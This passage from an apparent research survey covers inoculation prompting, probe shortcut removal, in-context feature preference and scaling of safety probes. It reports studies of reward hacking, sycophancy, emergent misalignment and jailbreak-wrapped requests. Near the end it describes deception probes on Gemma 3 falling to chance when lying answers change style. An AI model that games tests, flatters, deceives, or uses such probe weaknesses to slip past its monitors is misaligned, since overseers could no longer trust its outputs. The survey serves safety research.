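| Speak Spanish | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
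| Use capitals | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

The model trained with a neutral instruction learned to write in Spanish and to use capitals together, so it rarely did just one. Asking for capitals during training separated the two almost perfectly. Asking for Spanish separated them less reliably, and adding two words to the test prompt more than doubled the success rate. In GPT-4.1, asking for Spanish also weakened the model's use of capitals, which it was supposed to learn.

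Tan and colleagues propose that training mainly teaches a model the behaviors it had given a low probability. Suppose the training answers are in Spanish and in capitals, and the model gives each of these features a probability of 0.001. If the two are treated as independent, each adds 6.9 nats to the loss. An instruction that raises the probability of Spanish to 0.9 reduces the loss from Spanish to 0.1 nats, so almost all the remaining pressure to change the weights comes from the capitals.

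In one experiment, researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B to speak German when told "You are Alice." and Spanish when told "You are Bob." They then trained it on German answers with the Alice prompt, and it kept speaking Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the same training made it speak German as Bob too. The Alice prompt was worded the same way in both cases, so its effect must have come from what the model had learned to associate with it.

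### Prompts that elicit a trait tend to suppress it

If this explanation is right, prompts that bring out a trait more strongly before training should suppress it more afterwards. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, using many prompts in several settings. The Pearson correlation between the two effects was 0.90 for a spurious correlation in restaurant reviews, 0.69 for toxic replies on Reddit, and 0.57 both for sycophancy about mathematics and for *reward hacking* (here, writing code that passes the visible test without solving the problem) in the chat model Mixtral.

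The exceptions weaken the theory. None of the prompts made the base version of Qwen 2 reward hack before training, yet all reduced reward hacking after training. In Mixtral, an example of a hacked solution elicited no hacking but still worked well as an inoculation prompt. Small changes in wording also mattered more than elicitation can explain. In the sycophancy setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

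The restaurant review experiment by Wichers and colleagues comes closest to a test of competing features. They trained Llama 3 8B to give each review a sentiment score from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this correlation. The best inoculation prompt described the spurious training correlation and recovered most of the accuracy lost to it. Prompts that named food or shoe size instead did much worse.

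This data wasn't perfectly confounded. Knowing whether a review mentions ambiance still leaves two or three possible scores, so the model has to read the opinion to choose between them. The mathematics answers required the model to produce both habits, so a prompt that supplied one still left it the other to learn. In a contest between code and Spanish with only two labels, an instruction naming Spanish would account for every label and leave the model nothing to learn about code, so there is little reason to expect inoculation to work there. Naming the intended feature instead avoids this problem.

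Inoculation requires the developer to describe the unwanted trait in advance. A prompt that names the intended feature can work even against shortcuts she has never noticed, as long as the model understands that feature.

### Traits that come back

A model may still learn the unwanted trait but show it only when it sees the inoculation prompt or something similar. Tan and colleagues found evidence of this in experiments on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, becomes malicious in unrelated conversations. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" prevented most of this. But the inoculated model again gave some malicious answers when tested with a prompt describing it as writing code, even secure code. Tan and colleagues changed "can suppress" to "can reduce" in the title of the conference version of *Inoculation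 Prompting*.

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026), Riché and Warncke argue that researchers interpreting this method should consider that any fixed prompt in training can make what the model learns depend on that prompt. Removing the prompt at test time then weakens the unwanted trait, but can weaken the wanted one too. When they varied the prompt's wording across training examples, both traits became stronger in ordinary use. A developer who trains with a naming prompt should probably keep the same prompt when she runs the classifier.

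*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters. Prompts that ask for the trait also worked better than placebo prompts, which change the context just as much without describing the trait, so dependence on the prompt isn't the whole explanation.

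Suppressing a trait may also not be enough. A model that stops agreeing with a user's false claim still has to correct it, and *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculation rarely produced genuine corrections on a mathematics task designed to rule out shortcuts.

It is also unclear how precisely a developer must describe the behaviour. Mallen, who worked with Wichers on the earlier paper, notes that fine-tuning on fixed examples needs quite specific prompts, such as one describing the exact method of cheating on a test. General prompts have worked well at Anthropic in reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for its own answers.

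### Inoculation adapters

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the prompt with extra weights. They first trained a small add-on to the model, called an adapter, on data that shows only the unwanted trait. They then froze it, trained a second adapter on the data that shows both traits, and removed the first. As with a prompt, the unwanted trait is already present during the second stage, so training puts less pressure on the second adapter to learn it.

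An inoculation adapter works for traits that no prompt can bring out. In one of nine setups, the training answers were in French and encoded with a cipher that shifts the first letter of each word by seven places, the second by eight, and so on, so that "oui" becomes "vcr". The model was meant to learn to answer in French but not to use the cipher. It couldn't write in this cipher on request, and an inoculation prompt didn't stop it from learning the cipher. With an inoculation adapter, it learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although no ordinary French words appeared in training.

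Adapters also left fewer prompts that could bring the trait back. Models trained with an inoculation prompt became malicious again under prompts that merely resembled it, including "You are not a malicious, evil assistant." This didn't happen with the basic adapter in the three setups where it was tested. However, the basic adapter suppressed more of the wanted trait than an inoculation prompt did. Two variants that learn how strongly to apply the adapter kept more of the wanted trait, but some of the unexpected triggers returned. The size of the overall advantage is unclear because the uncertainty across the nine setups is wide.

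Two controls help explain the effect. A same-sized adapter with random weights made almost no difference, so freezing an arbitrary adapter isn't enough. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait somewhat reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait, perhaps because what the model learned depended on the adapter being present.

The method requires separate data in which the unwanted trait appears without the wanted one. This data can come from a different source, since adapters trained on unrelated conversations worked about as well as those trained on closely matched conversations. But it provides information that perfectly confounded data doesn't contain. For a classifier, the developer would have to know that Spanish is the shortcut and have examples that isolate it.

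### Removing a shortcut from a probe

Since instructions barely affect a passage-averaged probe, a developer may do better to change what the probe can read. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, proposed a method for this called SHIFT. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that approximates each activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

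$$x \approx \sum_i f_i v_i + b,$$

where $v_i$ is a direction, $b$ is a constant, and $f_i$ measures how strongly that direction is present, which for most directions is zero. People can often work out what text makes a particular unit $f_i$ active.

For each unit, SHIFT estimates how much the classifier's output would change if $f_i$ were set to zero. A person then inspects the most influential units and deletes those unrelated to the intended task. The earlier model has log-odds of $4s + 0.5c$, where $s$ stands for Spanish and $c$ for code. Deleting $s$ changes its output for Spanish code from 4.5 to 0.5 nats, while deleting $c$ changes it only to 4, so the Spanish unit ranks first. After the person deletes that unit, the model classifies by code in every cell, but only at 0.5 nats. Retraining on the same confounded data can then strengthen the code weight, because the Spanish unit no longer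 shrinks its gradient.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on a probe that distinguishes nurses from professors in short biographies. Every nurse in the training data was a woman and every professor a man. The probe's inputs were averaged activations from Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model. On test data in which gender and profession were unrelated, the probe was 63% accurate. After SHIFT and retraining, it reached 93%, the same as a probe trained on data without this gender confound.

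Other researchers later objected that this task is too easy to show what the method can do. Marks and colleagues had deleted 55 units without retraining the model, which gave 88.5% accuracy overall and 76% in the worst of the four groups. Ten of these units act directly on the input words, before the model has processed them in context. Deleting only those ten gave 85.6% overall and 72.3% in the worst group. Deleting only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%, so the worst group's accuracy depended mostly on deleting the units that reflect individual words.

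The critics then tried a method without the autoencoder. They deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies and trained a new probe on an early layer, which reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group. On the later layer that Marks and colleagues had used, the same method reached only 86.5% overall. It also requires the developer to know in advance that gender is the shortcut, whereas with SHIFT she could discover this by inspecting the units.

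The critics don't claim that SHIFT is a bad method, and they mention follow-up studies with promising results on harder data. Their objection matters most for safety-relevant features. A developer can remove gender from a biography by deleting a short list of words, but no such list separates flattery from sincere praise, or a lie from an honest mistake. The critics suggest using SHIFT to improve a probe for deception, which would test whether it can separate features that depend on the meaning of a whole passage.

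## In-context learning: feature preference without a change of weights

With in-context learning, a model's answers to new texts show which feature it prefers when it has only read labelled examples. Suppose a developer's prompt contains these four reviews:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| A wonderful film! | 1 |
| The best soup in town! | 1 |
| The plot made no sense. | 0 |
| Our waiter ignored us. | 0 |

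The labels fit sentiment (1 for a positive review) and punctuation (1 for an exclamation mark) equally well. The developer then adds "A lovely evening." and lets the model supply the label. The model answers 1 if it follows sentiment and 0 if it follows punctuation. "What a dreadful hotel!" tests the opposite conflict, where sentiment gives 0 and punctuation gives 1.

Most of the evidence below comes from models released between 2019 and 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Current models usually also have much more training to follow instructions, which made a large difference in several of these experiments. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how current models would behave.

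### What GPT-3 preferred

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of test on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. They were davinci, the original model with about 175 billion parameters, and text-davinci-002, which had different pretraining data and additional instruction tuning. Each prompt contained 16 examples, eight per class, labeled 0 or 1. Half of the test texts came from each of the two conflict cells, so every answer followed either the feature that the dataset was built to test or a competing one.

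| Dataset | Standard feature | Some competing features | davinci follows standard feature | text-davinci-002 follows standard feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film and restaurant reviews | Sentiment | Final punctuation, length, film or restaurant | 89% | 97% |
| Online comments | Toxicity | Gender or religion mentioned, length | 46% | 46% |
| Sentence pairs | Whether one sentence follows from the other | Source of the text, shared words, negation | 32% | 66% |
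| Questions about a passage | Whether the answer is yes or no | Question word, passage length | 38% | 73% |

Both models followed sentiment over final punctuation at least 98% of the time. This doesn't look like simplicity bias, since an exclamation mark is about as simple as a feature can be. Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may work partly by recognising a task the model already knows. Reviews on the web often come with a judgement of their sentiment but hardly ever with a label for their punctuation, so a model would recognise the sentiment task more easily. Some theorists argue instead that a transformer in effect performs gradient descent on the examples as it reads them. If so, the earlier theories of training might apply here too, but they would need to explain why the models favoured sentiment over such a simple feature.

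Davinci's low scores on sentence pairs and questions may reflect a lack of ability more than a preference. When Si and colleagues replaced half the examples with conflict examples labelled by the standard feature, davinci still followed that feature only 53% of the time on sentence pairs and 54% on questions. It no longer followed the shallow features, but it didn't clearly follow the standard ones either. Text-davinci-002 reached about 77% on both, so it could do these tasks reasonably well.

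Of these features, toxicity is the closest to something a safety monitor would look for, and neither model preferred it. Even with the conflict examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 followed toxicity only 57.5% of the time. Human annotators often disagree about what is toxic, which may limit how high this score can be.

### Steering the choice from the prompt

Si and colleagues tried four ways to make the models follow a chosen feature. The first was an instruction that described the feature and what each label meant. The second replaced the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words, such as "short" and "long". The third added a fixed explanation to each example, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark", which led the model to write a similar sentence before its own answer. The fourth used counterexamples, replacing half of the prompt's examples with texts from the conflict cells.

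The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in how often each model followed the chosen feature. The figures for the standard feature leave out the reviews, where the models already followed it almost every time.

| Change to the prompt | davinci, to standard feature | text-davinci-002, to standard feature | davinci, to competing feature | text-davinci-002, to competing feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
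| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Counterexamples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions had almost no effect on davinci, despite its 175 billion parameters, but worked much better on the instruction-tuned model. This supports the earlier suspicion that naming prompts work well during training at 27 billion parameters partly because the larger model follows instructions better.

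Counterexamples were also not clearly the best method. On text-davinci-002, an instruction moved the answers further than counterexamples did, in both directions. This is striking because the competing feature no longer fits the labels once counterexamples are included, so a classifier that learned only from the examples could identify the intended feature.

The averages hide large differences between features. In the review experiments, text-davinci-002 strongly preferred sentiment at the start, and Si and colleagues tried to move it to other features. These are the percentages of answers that followed the chosen feature:

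| Chosen feature | Original prompt | Instruction | Label words | Explanations | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | 8% | 99% | 99.5% | 74% | 99% |
| Length | 1% | 19% | 72% | 57% | 24% |
| Words in capitals | 2% | 38% | 13% | 44% | 44% |
| Final punctuation | 1% | about 15% | 3% | 49.5% | 2% |

The model switched almost completely from sentiment to the subject of the review, but it kept following sentiment over punctuation even when half of the examples contradicted this. A model that gave the same answer to every text would score 50%, so the 49.5% for explanations is not a real exception.

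The strength of the original preference doesn't explain the difference, because the preference for length started nearly as low as the one for punctuation, yet label words raised it to 72%. Si and colleagues find that models are generally harder to steer towards features unrelated to meaning, which is consistent with most of the results in the table.

Some of the wording may also have lowered the scores. The label words for punctuation were "other" and "period", which don't mention exclamation marks. The instruction for length asked whether a review was longer than 40 words, then told the model to answer 1 if the review was shorter. A developer whose instruction fails should therefore try rewording it before concluding that the model's preference is fixed.

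An instruction to classify comments by toxicity raised text-davinci-002's score for that feature from 46% to 60%. Instructions to classify the same comments by competing features, such as the religion or gender they mentioned, raised the average score for those features from 54% to 77%. The model was better at detecting who a comment was about than whether it was toxic, so a toxicity classifier built this way would be vulnerable to that shortcut.

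### How people and models resolve ambiguity

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) compares models with people on similar prompts. Each sentence in the prompts contains two features that could determine the label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor location. Other sentences pair a religious leader with the gender of a pronoun, or a proper noun with negation.

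In one experiment, the prompt contained an example of each class and an instruction that either named the feature or replaced it with "[category withheld]". Without the name, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as expected when the examples fit both features. But people identified negation every time, apparently because it stood out to them. No model showed that preference, so a developer who thinks her examples are obviously about negation can't assume that a model will classify by it.

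When the instruction named the feature, people were perfect on five of the six tasks, and text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came close. Both were large models that OpenAI had also trained on human feedback, which is data collected from people to teach a model to do what they ask. Davinci, a large model without this training, did relatively poorly, as did smaller models that had it.

In another experiment, the two features varied independently over 20 examples, so the examples gradually revealed the task. After five examples, both features still fit the examples in only about one prompt in 16, because each example after the first has an even chance of ruling one out. Text-davinci-002 did significantly better than the human participants, but worse than an ideal learner that answers correctly as soon as only one feature fits. Tamkin and colleagues caution against calling this superhuman,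 since the participants may have become tired or distracted.

Size alone didn't help here either, since the smaller curie consistently beat davinci. Training on human feedback made curie worse and davinci much better. An experiment that varied only one of these factors would have been misleading about the other.

Tamkin and colleagues suspected that the human feedback data had included ambiguous examples, so they fine-tuned davinci on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of their tasks. On the other two tasks, the fine-tuned model matched text-davinci-002 and beat it over the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied gave no improvement. A model can apparently learn to look for the feature that distinguishes the examples, even when it wasn't trained on that feature. However, the tasks were short template sentences with only two candidate features, and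 real conversations have many more.

### Swapping the labels

Si and colleagues used 0 and 1 in their basic prompts because these labels have no meaning of their own. With "positive" and "negative" as labels, a model can ignore the examples and answer from what the words mean. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how far the examples can override these meanings by swapping the labels in the prompt, so that every positive review had the label "negative". They still scored the answers by the labels' usual meaning, so a model that learns the swapped rule scores below 50%, while one that ignores the examples keeps its normal accuracy.

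Swapping the labels in the prompt lowered text-davinci-002's average accuracy on six tasks from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it usually followed the swapped labels. Small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat. The original GPT-3 models, with about 350 million to 175 billion parameters, never fell clearly below guessing.

Wei, Lu and colleagues conclude that the ability to override the meaning of labels emerges with size. But they count the 175-billion-parameter davinci as a "small" model because it behaves like one, which makes the conclusion partly circular. Google's PaLM provides better evidence, because its versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters had the same training data and differed only in size. The larger PaLM models also followed the swapped labels more, which lowered accuracy to as little as 31%.

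Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, never scored below chance, even when all the labels were swapped. When the labels were the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat PaLM of the same size by 9.6 percentage points. Instruction tuning therefore made the models better at learning from examples, but it increased their use of familiar label meanings even more.

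A model that calls positive reviews "negative" in this experiment is still relying on their sentiment, so the experiment doesn't set two features of a text against each other. Model size instead changes how strongly the examples determine the answer. A model that learns more from its examples could also learn more from an accidental pattern in them.

### Shortcuts planted in a prompt

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested for this danger in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*. They used prompts with four labelled examples and added a common word or a neutral sentence such as "This is a shortcut." to every example of one class. They then added the same text to test texts of the other class and measured how much accuracy fell. Adding it only to the prompt usually changed accuracy by less than five points, so the loss came mostly from the conflict between the added text and the meaning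 of the test text.

They report that larger models lost more accuracy, and call them "lazy learners". The effect is much less regular than this suggests. Averaging their results over the four datasets, which cover sentiment and offensive language, gives these figures for Meta's OPT models:

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary texts | Loss from planted word | Loss from planted sentence | Accuracy with planted sentence |
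|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 84% | 9 points | 30 points | 55% |
| OPT-2.7B | 83% | 5 points | 31 points | 52% |
| OPT-6.7B | 87% | 9 points | 30 points | 57% |
| OPT-13B | 90% | 19 points | 33 points | 57% |

When the shortcut is a planted sentence, all four models lose almost the same amount of accuracy, and the two larger ones end up slightly more accurate than the two smaller ones. Only the 13-billion-parameter model stands out when the shortcut is a planted word, but on one set of product reviews it lost the least accuracy of the four when the shortcut was a sentence.

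Two GPT-2 models differ much more. The planted word lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 1 point on average and the larger model's by about 34. But the smaller model got only 50% to 52% on the ordinary texts, so it wasn't doing the task and had almost no accuracy to lose. The small models in the *Inverse Scaling* task about bets had the same problem.

Tang and colleagues also tested only one of the two conflict cells, texts that contain the planted sentence but belong to the other class. A model could learn to give the marked label whenever the planted sentence appears and to judge sentiment otherwise. It would fail on these texts but still do well on the untested cell, texts of the marked class without the planted sentence. The loss of accuracy therefore shows that the model uses the shortcut, but not how much it relies on it overall.

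The shortcut had the largest effect at the end of the text, just before the label. The model may simply find the same words earlier in the prompt and copy the label that followed them. One example can be enough. In prompts with eight examples, planting the sentence in one caused a larger loss than planting it in four. A developer who checks her prompt only for features shared by most of a class's examples would miss this kind of shortcut.

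A writing style such as Shakespearean English also worked as a shortcut. A shortcut based on style is closer to what might happen by accident, for instance if a developer takes all her examples of harmful advice from the same forum.

### Why a larger model might be easier to distract

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation. It studies a transformer with one simplified attention layer. Each prompt contains several inputs with numerical labels, and the model must predict the label of a new input. The label is a weighted sum of the input's features. These weights are drawn at random for each prompt, so the model must infer them from the examples.

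The argument starts from inputs that vary much more along some directions than others. A small model can use only $r$ of these directions, and the best choice is the $r$ with the most variation, because they contribute most to the labels on average. At test time, the model estimates each direction's weight from only a few examples, and every direction it uses adds some error to the prediction.

If the model was pretrained on long prompts, its expected squared error is roughly

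$$U + \frac{(r+1)C + rU + r\sigma^2}{M},$$

where $C$ is the part of the label's variance that comes from the directions the model uses, $U$ is the part from directions it leaves out, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of random noise in the example labels, and $M$ is the number of examples. Using more directions reduces $U$, but it also gives the noise more ways to affect the answer.

For example, suppose the prompt has 16 examples, two strong directions each contribute 0.5 to the variance of the label, and eight weaker ones each contribute 0.25. A small model uses the two strong directions, so $C = 1$ and $U = 2$. A large model uses all ten, so $C = 3$ and $U = 0$.

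| Variance of label noise | Small model's error | Large model's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.44 | 2.06 |
| 0.75 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 2.69 | 3.31 |

The large model does better on clean labels and worse on noisy ones. If the label depended only on the two strong directions, the large model would do worse even without noise, because the other eight directions would contribute nothing useful.

Shi and colleagues prove a similar result for a transformer with several attention heads, where the label depends on whether two hidden features match. If two of eight features are important, the smaller model picks up half as much irrelevant variation as the larger one. They also swapped labels in prompts for Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and the larger models again lost more accuracy.

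This theory explains only part of what Wei, Lu and colleagues found. Swapping a quarter of the labels at random adds noise, which the theory predicts will hurt larger models more. Swapping all of them only reverses the sign of every weight in the regression model. Neither $C$ nor $U$ depends on the sign, so small and large models should learn the swapped rule as easily as the original one. But actual small models stick to the usual meanings of "positive" and "negative". The theory can't predict this because its labels are numbers with no prior meaning.

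The planted shortcuts of Tang and colleagues are a better fit, though they aren't random noise either. An unusual word probably lies along a weak direction that a large model can use but a small model leaves out. Under the theorem, a model that uses a weaker direction also gives it a larger internal weight to compensate for its small variation, so a planted word could strongly affect the answer. This would match the finding that the planted word affects OPT-13B more. A planted sentence causes a similar loss at every size, which would also fit if the sentence affects directions that even the small models use. But this second explanation comes after the fact, and a proper test would be to measure those directions in the OPT models.

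Shi and colleagues offer some direct evidence from the attention weights of Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. When they added an irrelevant sentence to each review, the smaller model attended mainly to the review, while the larger one attended to both the review and the added sentence. This is consistent with distraction, but as with the earlier LLaMA study, attention to a sentence doesn't show that the sentence changed the answer.

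"Size" also has a narrower meaning in this theory than in the experiments. It is the number of directions or attention heads available to a very simple network. It doesn't include instruction tuning or human feedback, which sometimes mattered more than parameter count in the experiments on GPT-3 and PaLM.

### The feature contests in a prompt

Unlike these experiments, a small check in *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, the source of the Qwen3-1.7B contests, used the same feature pairs for in-context learning and fine-tuning. It put confounded examples in the prompt instead of training on them. Across 32 pairs, the results had a Spearman correlation of about 0.63 with the ranking from fine-tuning.

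In-context learning probably agrees with fine-tuning less well than the passage-averaged probe does, although they describe the two as about equally good. The probe's 0.63 is for all 37 features, but the in-context check used the earlier set of 21, on which the probe reached 0.87. The in-context result is also uncertain because it is based on only 32 pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, the 95% range would be roughly 0.35 to 0.8.

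The preferences were about one-sixth as strong with in-context learning as with fine-tuning. A fine-tuning margin of 12 nats, which is near certainty, would correspond to about 2 nats in context, or a probability of 88%. A margin of 3 nats would shrink to 0.5 nats, or 62%, which variation between prompts could easily obscure.

The researchers note that the 1.7-billion-parameter model can barely classify from examples in a prompt. The small margins could therefore come from its general difficulty with the task, as in the smaller GPT-2 model, rather than from a difference between prompting and training. Repeating the check on Qwen3.6-27B would help separate these explanations, though the check would also need to include more of the safety-relevant features.

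## Probes for deception and harm across model sizes

Developers who monitor a model for lies or harmful requests often use a probe, because the model has already computed the activations and reading them takes almost no extra compute. In the feature contests, where lying and other safety-relevant features always competed with another feature, most of them stayed weak even at 27 billion parameters. But when no other feature competes, probes detect lying and harm clearly better in larger models.

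### How error falls with model size and labels

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 *base models* (models before post-training) from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They built six datasets, covering the truth of factual statements, sycophancy, violations of a content policy, harmful requests, harmful requests inside a *jailbreak* (text written to make a model comply), and harmful requests hidden in data that an agent reads. They trained each probe on between 32 and one million labels.

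The study compared a linear probe, which reads the last token of the prompt at a single layer, with a design called CC++, which reads every layer at every token and takes the highest smoothed score in the text. Each probe's error is 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0.

On truth judgement with a million labels, the error of CC++ fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest. A power law fits all seven sizes well:

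$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions, $A = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.22$. Each doubling of model size multiplies the error by $2^{-0.22} = 0.86$, so halving the error takes a model about 23 times as large.

With fewer labels the error is higher. Wu and Wei describe it by

$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}},$$

where $D$ is the number of labels and $B = 3{,}400$. With no labels the fraction is 1 and the probe guesses. As labels accumulate, the fraction shrinks and the error approaches the floor $E(N)$. Since $D$ is multiplied by $\sqrt{N}$, a model four times as large needs half as many labels to cover the same share of the distance to its floor.

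For a model with 7 billion parameters and 10,000 labels, the error floor is $0.15 \times 7^{-0.22} \approx 0.098$. The fraction is $3{,}400 / (3{,}400 + 26{,}500) \approx 0.114$, which adds $0.402 \times 0.114 \approx 0.046$. The predicted error is therefore about 0.14, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Unlimited labels would only raise the AUROC to 0.90.

Using a single constant for all model sizes is a simplification. The 0.5-billion-parameter model needed 8,200 labels to get halfway to its floor, while the formula gives about 4,800. Across all the Qwen2.5 measurements, the formula was typically off by 0.03 and at most by 0.115.

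The laws can help a developer decide between collecting more labels and switching models. In one example, Wu and Wei wanted to reduce the error to 0.13. Laws fitted to models of up to 7 billion parameters predicted that the 7-billion model would need 14,900 labels and the 14-billion model 7,230. They defined cost as parameters times labels, which made the larger model about 5% cheaper, and measurements confirmed that it was cheaper. The case for the larger model would be much stronger for a developer who pays people to write labels. Across 45 such choices, the laws were right about which option was cheaper in 73%, compared with 58% for the best alternative rule.

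The laws also predict which probe design will work better for a given number of labels. The last-token probe is better with few labels and CC++ with many. For Qwen2.5-32B, laws fitted to smaller models predicted that CC++ would overtake the last-token probe at 9,300 labels, and the measured value was 9,100.

### Differences between model families

Both laws held in all five families on truth judgement, but with very different constants.

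| Family | Sizes tested | Error multiplied by, per doubling of size | Labels needed to get halfway to the floor at 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 0.76 | 140 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 0.79 | 440 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.86 | 1,200 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 0.89 | 1,000 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 0.93 | 510 |

Some of this spread may be noise, since most families offer few sizes. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models, $\alpha$ ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, so in one pair the larger model was slightly worse. The estimate became stable only when the sizes spanned a factor of about ten. Comparing two neighbouring sizes therefore gives only weak evidence of the effect of size, even within one family.

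To test extrapolation, they fitted the laws to at least three of a family's smallest models and predicted the error for the next larger model. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest fitted models was within 0.02 in 54% of cases. A difference of 0.02 is small when the measured error is 0.14, but it is more than a third of the 0.056 measured for the largest Qwen2.5 model, so the predictions are least informative for the probes with the lowest error.

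Larger models had lower error in every combination of task and family, though sometimes only slightly. For policy violations on Gemma-4, $\alpha$ was 0.04, so doubling the model's size removes less than 3% of the error. In a smaller check, the chat versions of Qwen2.5 had a similar slope for truth judgement and a lower error at every size.

### What the paired examples remove

The examples in all six datasets come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps" is false. Each false answer is the correct answer for another person. A request for help printing passable "twenty pound" notes is paired with a harmless one about "stage money", and in the jailbreak dataset both requests appear inside the same jailbreak text.

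Wu and Wei built these pairs because word choice alone can predict the labels in public safety datasets. On 14 such datasets, a classifier that used only which words a text contained scored an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. On seven of them, CC++ reached at least 0.90 with only 32 labels, which left little room to measure any effect of model size.

If both members of every pair are in English, the language difference $a$ in the earlier derivation is zero, and the probe's direction comes only from the difference $b$ between true and false statements. An error of 0.098 then means that a probe can read truth fairly well from a 7-billion-parameter model when almost nothing else predicts the label. The laws therefore describe how well truth can be decoded, but they don't show whether a larger model's probe would rely on truth if all the false statements were in Spanish.

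Pairing did not remove every cue. Two of the relations in the truth test, including the one between people and their given names, can be judged partly from spelling. A classifier that used this cue scored 0.85 on one and 0.61 on the other. For the harmful requests, Wu and Wei halved the imbalance in the word "never", but among about 520,000 pairs, those with "never" only on the harmful side still outnumbered those with it only on the harmless side by 7,377.

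A larger limitation of the sycophancy dataset is that the assistant agrees with the user in every example, and the label depends on whether the user's claim is false. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting false claims, without using the assistant's reply. To detect flattery, a developer would also need examples in which the assistant disagrees with a false claim.

Its replies are also *off-policy*, meaning that the monitored model did not write them. Wu and Wei inserted a fixed reply such as "Yes, that's right." and recorded each model's activations on it. These may be quite different from the activations of a model generating its own flattering reply, so the laws may not carry over to monitoring a model's own answers.

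### Deception probes and changes of style

The examples in most deception datasets aren't paired this closely. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) had each Gemma 3 chat model answer 1,000 factual questions under two system prompts, one asking for honest answers and one for deliberately false ones. (This is a different Kumar from the one who compared fine-tuning with linear probing.) The probe read the last token of the answer.

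The probes' AUROC on new questions of the same kind was at least 0.998 at every model size. Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, including pirate speech, slang and sarcasm, and applied the same probes.

| Gemma 3 model | Ordinary answers | Average over eight styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| 12 billion | 0.999 | 0.609 |
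| 27 billion | 1.000 | 0.485 |

From 4 billion parameters upwards, the probes did worse on larger models, and at 27 billion they did no better than chance. Kumar's explanation is that the probes had learned superficial differences between ordinary honest and dishonest answers, and that larger models remove more of those differences because they follow style instructions more faithfully.

Kumar argues from a second experiment on the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models that larger models are not inherently harder to monitor. The training data for the new probes also included answers in four of the styles. On the other four, the probes averaged 0.979 on the smaller model and 0.983 on the larger one. The larger model's activations must therefore contain a signal that survives changes of style, which counts against the idea that it represents deception and style together.

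Varied training data deserve less of the credit than the jump from 0.485 to 0.983 suggests. The first experiment read layer 27 of the largest model and the second read layer 34, as Kumar acknowledges. These are the scores on the four styles that neither probe saw in training:

| Probe on the 27-billion-parameter model | Average AUROC on the four unseen styles |
|---|---|
| Layer 27, ordinary training answers | 0.485 |
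| Layer 34, ordinary training answers | 0.921 |
| Layer 34, ordinary and styled training answers | 0.983 |

Most of the recovery came with the change of layer, and training on styled answers added 0.062. This strengthens the case that large models are not inherently worse, because a probe trained only on ordinary answers scored 0.916 on the 4-billion-parameter model in the same comparison. But it weakens Kumar's claim that narrow training data explain the whole collapse. Probes at both layers were nearly perfect on ordinary answers, so a developer who used ordinary data to choose a layer could not tell which one would fail.

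### Failed lies

The models often answered correctly even when told to lie, and this may have happened in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive. These examples form a conflict cell, because the instruction is deceptive but the answer is true.

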